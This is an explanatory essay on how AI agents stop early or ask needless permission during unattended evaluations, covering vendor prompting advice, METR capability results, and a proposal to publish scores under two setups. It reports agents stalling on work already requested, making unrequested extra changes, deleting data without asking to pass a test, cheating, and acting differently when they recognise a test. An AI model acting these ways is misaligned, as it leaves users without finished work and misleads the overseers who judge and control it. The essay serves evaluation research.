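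Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* says that, on complex unattended work, the successor model still sometimes announces its next step and stops, or asks "Shall I apply this?" about something the user has already requested. The suggested prompt opens by telling the model that it is operating autonomously and that the user isn't watching and can't answer questions. Anthropic says this opening accounts for much of the prompt's effect. None of the experiments from earlier in 2026 had tested such a sentence on its own. Anthropic gives no figures, so its statement doesn't replace a controlled test, but it comes from the developer that can test the model most easily.

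The same prompt tells Fable 5.1 to proceed with reversible steps and to stop for destructive actions or real changes of scope. Anthropic warns that the prompt may also make the model less likely to ask about ambiguous requests. If questions remain, a second addition tells the agent to first do everything that doesn't depend on the answer, then state an assumption and continue, unless a wrong guess would be unsafe or make the work useless.

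In the earlier example, an agent that follows this advice repairs both faults, chooses the more likely answer to whether deleted customers belong in the export file, and mentions the choice at the end. If it still asks, the repairs are already on disk when the run ends, so the question harms the result much less than one asked before any work. Anthropic also suggests a tool that lets an agent show the user a message without ending its turn. An evaluator could provide the same tool in an unattended run, though Anthropic says Fable 5 rarely uses it unless the prompt tells it to.

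Fable 5.1 can also do more than the user asked. When it adds a feature, it may fix nearby code, extend other behaviour or leave behind more test files than the change needs. Anthropic found that it made substantially fewer extra changes when instructed to report them instead of making them, with no measurable change in task success. A grader that checks only task success would therefore give an agent that repairs the export program the same score even if it also rewrote the login page.

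The balance differs between models of the same family. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists early stopping in long agent prompts among the topics for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. For Claude Opus 5, the topics instead include task scope and over-verification (too much checking). Giving both models the same persistence prompt might correct a fault in one and worsen a fault in the other.

### METR's November update

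METR replaced its earlier account of AI progress on 20 November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new tests of abilities that could speed up AI research; its full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The new suite includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

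A horizon that long limits how many runs early stops can end. Suppose fatal stops alone gave an agent a half-life of eight hours of human task time, as in the earlier example of accumulating risks. Only 3% of its runs on 40-hour tasks would avoid a fatal stop (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03), so it could not succeed on half of them. If GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is about 40 hours, fatal stops end at most half of its runs at that length, and probably far fewer, since ordinary errors must cause some of the failures. This is weak evidence of how the model would behave in an untuned scaffold.

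Premature stopping is harder to recognize in the open-ended tasks. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations in one task, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. An agent designing an evaluation has no check comparable to rerunning a repaired program to see whether records are still missing. If it submits a weak design after an hour, an evaluator can't easily tell whether it stopped too soon or would have produced nothing better in ten hours. Giving some agents more time, or giving their drafts to fresh agents, would help evaluators tell which is true.

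### Is a check-in a fault?

People who treat check-ins as an artefact want a test to measure what a model can do. METR fixes such failures because anyone misusing a model could easily do the same. The 2026 guides from OpenAI and Anthropic strengthen this argument, since they include wording that discourages needless questions, which a customer can paste into a prompt in a minute. A score from a run that ended at "Shall I apply this?" is therefore weak evidence of what the model could do for someone who had followed the guides.

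The opposing view is that a good agent should pause before a consequential step. Suppose the agent finds that it can repair the export program only by deleting and rebuilding the customer database. On a real system it should ask first, because a mistake could permanently destroy records. In a test on a disposable machine, an agent that asks scores zero, while one that deletes the database without asking may score one. If the evaluator then adds instructions until the first agent stops asking, the test measures what the model can do but loses some information about what it will do.

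Sorting the pauses by what the agent was about to do resolves much of the disagreement. Hardly anyone defends asking permission to do exactly what the user asked. OpenAI and Anthropic both tell developers to discourage those requests but to keep the pause before destructive actions. Vague tasks are harder because a prompt that removes needless questions may also remove useful ones.

People also disagree about how much conduct matters at present. In its report on Sol, METR says it focused on capability because it considers capability the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control with current models. It expects alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers intend, to matter more as capabilities improve. That is a good reason to repair check-ins when testing whether a model could be dangerous, but a weaker one when a company wants to know whether to leave the agent alone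 with its customer records overnight.

Testing a model as people use it doesn't settle the matter either. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) recommends relying on tests that match real use. The benchmark consists of puzzle games that a model has to learn without instructions. Sol scored 13.3% in the official scaffold, which discarded its private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages as the history grew. It scored 38.3% when its reasoning was kept and older messages were summarized, as in OpenAI's products. But real use of Codex often includes a person who can answer the agent, so a faithful test might need a simulated user, whose replies could give the agent help as well as permission.

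### Publishing both figures

An evaluator can run the same tasks under two setups. The first uses the product's ordinary prompt and approval rules, and nobody intervenes when the agent stops early. The second uses the best available fixes: a truthful statement that nobody will answer and that the machine is disposable, a message telling the agent to continue, and a scaffold that suits the model. Both setups should be run on every task, because rerunning only the failures would inflate the second score.

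Invented results for 100 runs in each set might look like this:

| How the run ended | Ordinary settings | With the fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent finished and passed | 50 | 58 |
| Agent finished and failed | 35 | 40 |
| Agent asked about work the task already covered | 10 | 0 |
| Agent stopped before a destructive step | 5 | 2 |

A safety evaluator estimating what the model could do should use the figure of 58. A company that plans to run the agent unattended under ordinary settings should expect 50 successes. Another 10 runs ended because the agent asked needless questions, which a better prompt might prevent. The last row is relevant to both readers because it shows that the fixes removed three of the five pauses before destructive steps. That is reasonable if the agent believed the machine was disposable, but alarming if the only change was an instruction never to stop.

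The table still leaves out agents that took a destructive step without asking and then passed. An evaluator has to search the transcripts to find them, as METR already does for cheating. The same software and reviewers could also look for unrequested actions. Recording cheating separately in both sets would show whether the fixes made it more common.

Running everything twice takes a lot of time. METR says its roughly 1,000 runs per model should in theory take about a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks. An evaluator short of time could use the ordinary settings on a random sample of tasks. If 10 of 100 independent runs ended with needless questions, the true rate would probably be between about 5% and 18%, which is precise enough to show whether this is rare or common.

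Reporting two scores for one model is not new. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the benchmark's neutral scaffold and 99.9% in OpenAI's own. Someone who saw only the higher score would overestimate how well the model copes with a generic scaffold, while the lower score alone would lead them to badly underestimate what it can do. Figures for stopping could mislead in the same way, so a developer that quotes the high score to customers shouldn't be able to quote only the low one to a safety regulator.

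The score from ordinary settings can also mislead because a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. METR observed that Sol had substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. A model that recognizes a test may delete data that it would ask about on a customer's machine, or it may be more careful than it would be in real use. Evaluators would have to compare its pauses with records of supervised use, such as Anthropic's data on Claude Code, before using the score to predict its behavior outside the test.
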